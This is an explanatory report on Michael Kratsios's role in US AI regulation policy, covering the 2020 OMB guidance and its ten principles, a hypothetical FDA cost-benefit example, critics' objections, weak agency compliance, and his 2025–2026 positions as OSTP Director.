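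Kratsios had given two other reasons for light regulation in a speech in Paris in May 2019, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted principles for trustworthy AI. He said that the West would lose its competitive edge to authoritarian governments if it rushed to regulate. He also warned against speculating about harms that had not happened, arguing that policy should follow evidence and that governments could gather evidence only by allowing innovation first. LittleSis, an online database of influential people, has a copy of the speech.

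The argument about speed works well against detailed technical specifications, but less well against rules that set a required result and let companies choose the method. The argument about evidence is reasonable for small or reversible harms, which regulators can watch and correct. It is much weaker for rare, severe accidents, because there may be no clear evidence until one happens.

Kratsios also used the Paris speech to appeal to allies, who he said shared "common values" with the United States, according to LittleSis's copy of his opening remarks. He publicly represented American support for the OECD principles, though the speech doesn't show that he negotiated them. Later in 2020 he argued for closer alignment between American and European rules. According to the advocacy site Digital Liberty, he thought the "balkanization" of regulation would help China.

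### The Senate hearing

*Industries of the Future* (2023), the Senate Commerce Committee's printed record of the 15 January hearing, lists five witnesses: Kratsios, the heads of the NSF and NIST, and two members of the Federal Communications Commission. Droegemeier was not among them. Senator Roger Wicker, the chairman, had just introduced a bill to double federal spending on the Industries of the Future by 2022, and Kratsios welcomed it.

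In his written testimony, *Industries of the Future*, Kratsios (2020) named four "pillars" of the administration's policy for all five industries: fundamental research, workforce development, light-touch regulation and international engagement. His examples of a light touch were removing obstacles to 5G networks and letting companies test commercial drones, so the administration had not devised the approach specifically for AI. He said the AI guidance would make agencies consider ways to reduce barriers to the technology before they regulated it.

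### The draft guidance

The draft, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, came from OMB's acting director, Russell Vought (2020). It covered only AI developed and used outside the federal government, and only "narrow" AI, meaning systems that learn a specialised task from data. It explicitly excluded "general" AI, which Vought called more theoretical and which included systems that could match people across many kinds of work or improve their own abilities.

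He gave agencies ten principles to consider:

1. Public trust: promote reliable AI and address risks to privacy, individual rights and civil liberties.
2. Public participation: let people comment at every stage of rulemaking.
3. Scientific integrity: use high-quality information and be open about a system's strengths, weaknesses and biases.
4. Risk assessment: decide which risks are acceptable, without trying to remove every foreseeable one.
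5. Benefits and costs: compare AI with whatever it would replace.
6. Flexibility: set performance goals and avoid prescribing designs.
7. Fairness: consider whether a system adds to unlawful discrimination or reduces it.
8. Disclosure: consider whether people need to know that they are dealing with AI.
9. Safety and security: protect systems and their data, and guard against malicious use.
10. Coordination: share experience with other agencies and keep policies consistent.

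Before applying these principles, an agency had to decide that federal regulation was necessary. Vought told agencies to avoid holding AI to "such an impossibly high standard that society cannot enjoy" its benefits. If existing rules were enough, or a new one would cost more than it was worth, an agency could do nothing or choose one of three non-regulatory options: issuing guidance for its sector, running pilot programmes with exemptions from existing rules, or relying on voluntary industry technical standards.

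In a technical appendix that covered risk in more detail, Vought noted that an AI system's pursuit of its defined goals "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent", which researchers call the alignment problem. He told agencies to consider backup systems and ways of controlling a failing AI system for high-risk uses, and said disclosure or consumer education might be enough for low-risk ones.

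### A rule for medical imaging

Suppose the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) were considering a rule for software that helps radiologists find cancer. The figures here are invented. In 10,000 scans, 100 of which show a cancer, radiologists working alone miss 20 cancers and raise 500 false alarms. With the software, they miss 12 cancers and raise 700 false alarms.

Under the guidance, the FDA would compare the software with the radiologists working alone. It would weigh eight extra cancers found against 200 extra false alarms and check whether all groups of patients benefited. Requiring the software to catch every cancer before allowing its use would be the "impossibly high standard" that Vought warned against.

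The FDA might still worry that the software would perform worse in hospitals whose patients differed from those in its training data. The agency could require every hospital to test the software locally or encourage a voluntary testing standard. The guidance called for monetary values where possible, so suppose the agency valued preventing each missed cancer at $200,000.

| Option | Yearly cost | Missed cancers prevented | Value | Net benefit |
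|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory testing | $4 million | 30 | $6 million | $2 million |
| Voluntary standard, widely followed | $1 million | 25 | $5 million | $4 million |
| Voluntary standard, often ignored | $1 million | 12 | $2.4 million | $1.4 million |

Although the compulsory rule is worth more than it costs, the agency should choose it over the voluntary standard only if many hospitals would ignore the standard. The agency therefore has to predict how hospitals will behave, and it may have little evidence for that prediction when the technology is new.

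### Message and authority

If the FDA had gone ahead with a significant rule, it would have sent the draft to OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews major regulations, and would not have needed Kratsios's approval. Executive Order 13859 made OMB's director responsible for the guidance, with input from Droegemeier and two White House policy councils. The CTO had no formal role.

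Kratsios's public role obscured this arrangement. Polit reported that OSTP had issued the memo, and Kratsios's written testimony credited the guidance to "the White House" without mentioning OMB. Droegemeier told Congress that February that Kratsios had been leading the effort, which is the best evidence that Kratsios did more than present the guidance. The executive order would have let Droegemeier claim that credit himself. Kratsios probably led OSTP's share of the work, but Vought made the decision to issue the guidance.

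### Senator Bennet's letter

The day before the CES session, WIRED reported that the principles might deter regulation at a time when many people thought AI increasingly needed it (Knight, *White House Favors a Light Touch in Regulating AI*, 2020). Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, made a broader complaint in a letter to Kratsios, which he released on 31 January. He called the principles "little more than gauzy generalities" (Office of Senator Michael Bennet, *Bennet Criticizes Trump Administration's Lack of Seriousness to Secure U.S. Leadership*, 2020).

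Bennet objected that the principles barely mentioned privacy and civil rights and made no reference to working with allies. The draft's seventh principle was about discrimination, however, and in a section after the ten principles Vought told agencies to discuss consistent approaches to AI with other countries. Bennet's objection about privacy was more accurate, since Vought named privacy as a risk several times but required no particular protection.

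He also thought the principles were vague enough to invite endless lawsuits from industry and to give the White House an effective veto over agencies' rules. The administration could reply that OIRA's reviews rested on a 1993 executive order, and that agencies needed flexibility to apply the principles to particular cases. That is a reasonable defence of general principles, but Vought did not say which principle should take priority when two conflicted, which would have left OIRA plenty of room to object to a rule it disliked.

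Bennet warned that such vague federal principles could lead to more local regulation in the states, the opposite of what the administration wanted. Vought had told agencies that they could sometimes use their powers against burdensome and inconsistent state laws, but should consider holding back where the country didn't need a uniform standard, which would leave states free to write their own rules. The administration was still trying to solve this problem in 2026.

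In the rest of the letter, Bennet criticised proposed cuts to the NSF, weak support for retraining and tighter limits on skilled immigration, none of which the regulatory guidance could have fixed. The February budget partly addressed these concerns with a promise to double non-defence AI research, though it would still have cut the NSF overall.

### The final memorandum

Vought's final *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (17 November 2020) kept the ten principles. In *White House Finalizes AI Regulatory Framework and Directs Agencies to Develop Plans*, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine compared the final guidance with the draft and found "a slight shift towards possible regulations".

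Several changes support that reading. Vought added public health, safety and security to the risks agencies had to assess. He acknowledged that narrow, evidence-based rules could help American companies, and that a rule that reduced accidents could increase public trust. He also changed "should" to "must" in the instruction that agencies give the public ample opportunity to take part in rulemaking.

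Other changes favored less regulation. Vought told agencies to avoid mandates that would harm innovation and to show a clear public need for any rule they proposed. He said regulations should presumably allow an AI application if it reduced a risk that would otherwise exist. He also added voluntary frameworks, such as shared datasets, tools and guidelines, as a fourth non-regulatory option. The final version was more detailed than the draft but took a similarly light-touch approach.

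Vought still focused on narrow AI but dropped the sentence that excluded general AI. He did not explain the change or add instructions for dealing with more general systems.

The Brookings commentary *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* praised the final text's preference for sector-specific rules proportionate to risk. It objected to Vought's use of the principles as a checklist for agencies to work through before they could make a rule. It also disputed his remark that many AI applications raise no new issues, since others do, including software that affects hiring, health care and vehicle safety. It added that OIRA's small staff might lack the expertise to review such rules well.

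The administration's best answer is that agencies already had to weigh costs and benefits before regulating any technology. Vought presented the principles as applying those older practices and allowed for targeted rules where the risks justified them.

The Brookings criticism still holds despite this answer, because the extra work fell mainly on agencies that wanted to act. An agency proposing a rule had to explain the need for it and compare the alternatives, while one that did nothing didn't have to make a similar case. Vought also asked every agency with relevant powers to report existing regulatory barriers to AI and any rules it was planning, but did not ask about harms that existing rules failed to cover.

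### How far agencies complied

Agencies had to send their plans to OIRA by 17 May 2021 and publish them online, but most apparently did not. Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho searched for evidence from more than 200 federal agencies for Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022). They found that 88 per cent of the agencies they examined had failed to provide a plan identifying their powers to regulate AI.

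Some agencies may have sent OMB plans without publishing them, so the true figure could be lower. One published response, the Department of Energy's *M-21-06* (2021), is a single sentence in which the department says it has "no information" to give.

The deadline fell four months after Trump left office, so the Biden administration bore much of the responsibility for enforcing it. Lawrence, Cui and Ho blamed a lack of leadership and resources in the agencies and nationally. The guidance did not produce the public account of federal AI regulation that Vought had ordered, though Kratsios's message may have influenced companies or foreign governments.

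### Kratsios as OSTP Director

Kratsios returned to the White House in 2025 as OSTP Director. He is also an Assistant to the President, a rank Trump never gave Droegemeier. The CES programme entry *America's AI Future* lists him under both titles as a speaker on 7 January 2026, six years to the day after OMB released the draft guidance.

Kratsios now has formal authority over work that he earlier led mainly in public. In a May 2026 interview, transcribed in the Milken Institute's *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (2026), he said that he and Vought write the annual memo on research priorities, which Droegemeier used to sign. His interviewer called him an architect of the AI Action Plan, the national strategy that Trump released in July 2025. The White House's *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* lists the plan's three parts as faster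 innovation, infrastructure for AI, and international diplomacy and security.

Kratsios's views on regulation have changed little. In the interview he said that a single law for all AI "kind of falls apart" and that Europe's attempt had not gone well. He wanted the FDA to regulate AI for medical diagnosis and the aviation regulator to regulate commercial drones. He also called for one national framework to replace differing state laws, which he said favour large companies that can afford lawyers in all 50 states. He had also argued for sector-specific rules and a national standard in testimony to Congress that January.

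These positions are compatible, since Congress could stop states from writing their own AI laws and leave the details to sector regulators. General-purpose models are harder to regulate by sector. When his interviewer asked who should regulate chatbots, Kratsios said the FDA would handle their use in health care and existing criminal law would cover crimes. But a model that is good at finding security flaws creates a risk before anyone uses it in a particular sector. To address that risk, he proposed that the government build the capacity to test models for cyber, biological and nuclear risks. This proposal is the clearest addition to his earlier approach, since the 2020 guidance contained no comparable plan.

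In September 2026, Kratsios took the light-touch approach to the G20. TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI* reported that he urged governments to adopt the "Carolina Principles", under which they would apply existing law first and write new rules only for problems it could not cover. China had reportedly signed up, although its government had not confirmed this. Chinese support would be a notable change, because in Paris Kratsios had presented light regulation as a way for democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for safety testing at the same meeting.

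Later that month Kratsios was blunter with AI companies that wanted to slow down. He told Fox News that a company which believed its technology was unsafe could stop without the government forcing it to, according to a Business Insider report relayed by the Chinese site 凤凰网科技 in *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had recently called for a slower pace and stronger regulation, with support from the heads of several rival companies. Kratsios's reply doesn't address competition. A company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful rival, so even a worried company has reason to want rules that bind everyone.

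Kratsios was still OSTP Director at the time of that interview, but he may have to share responsibility for AI policy again. On 2 October, Scripps News's *Jay Clayton set to be tapped as administration's new AI czar* (2026) reported that Trump was expected to put Clayton in charge of AI regulation policy.
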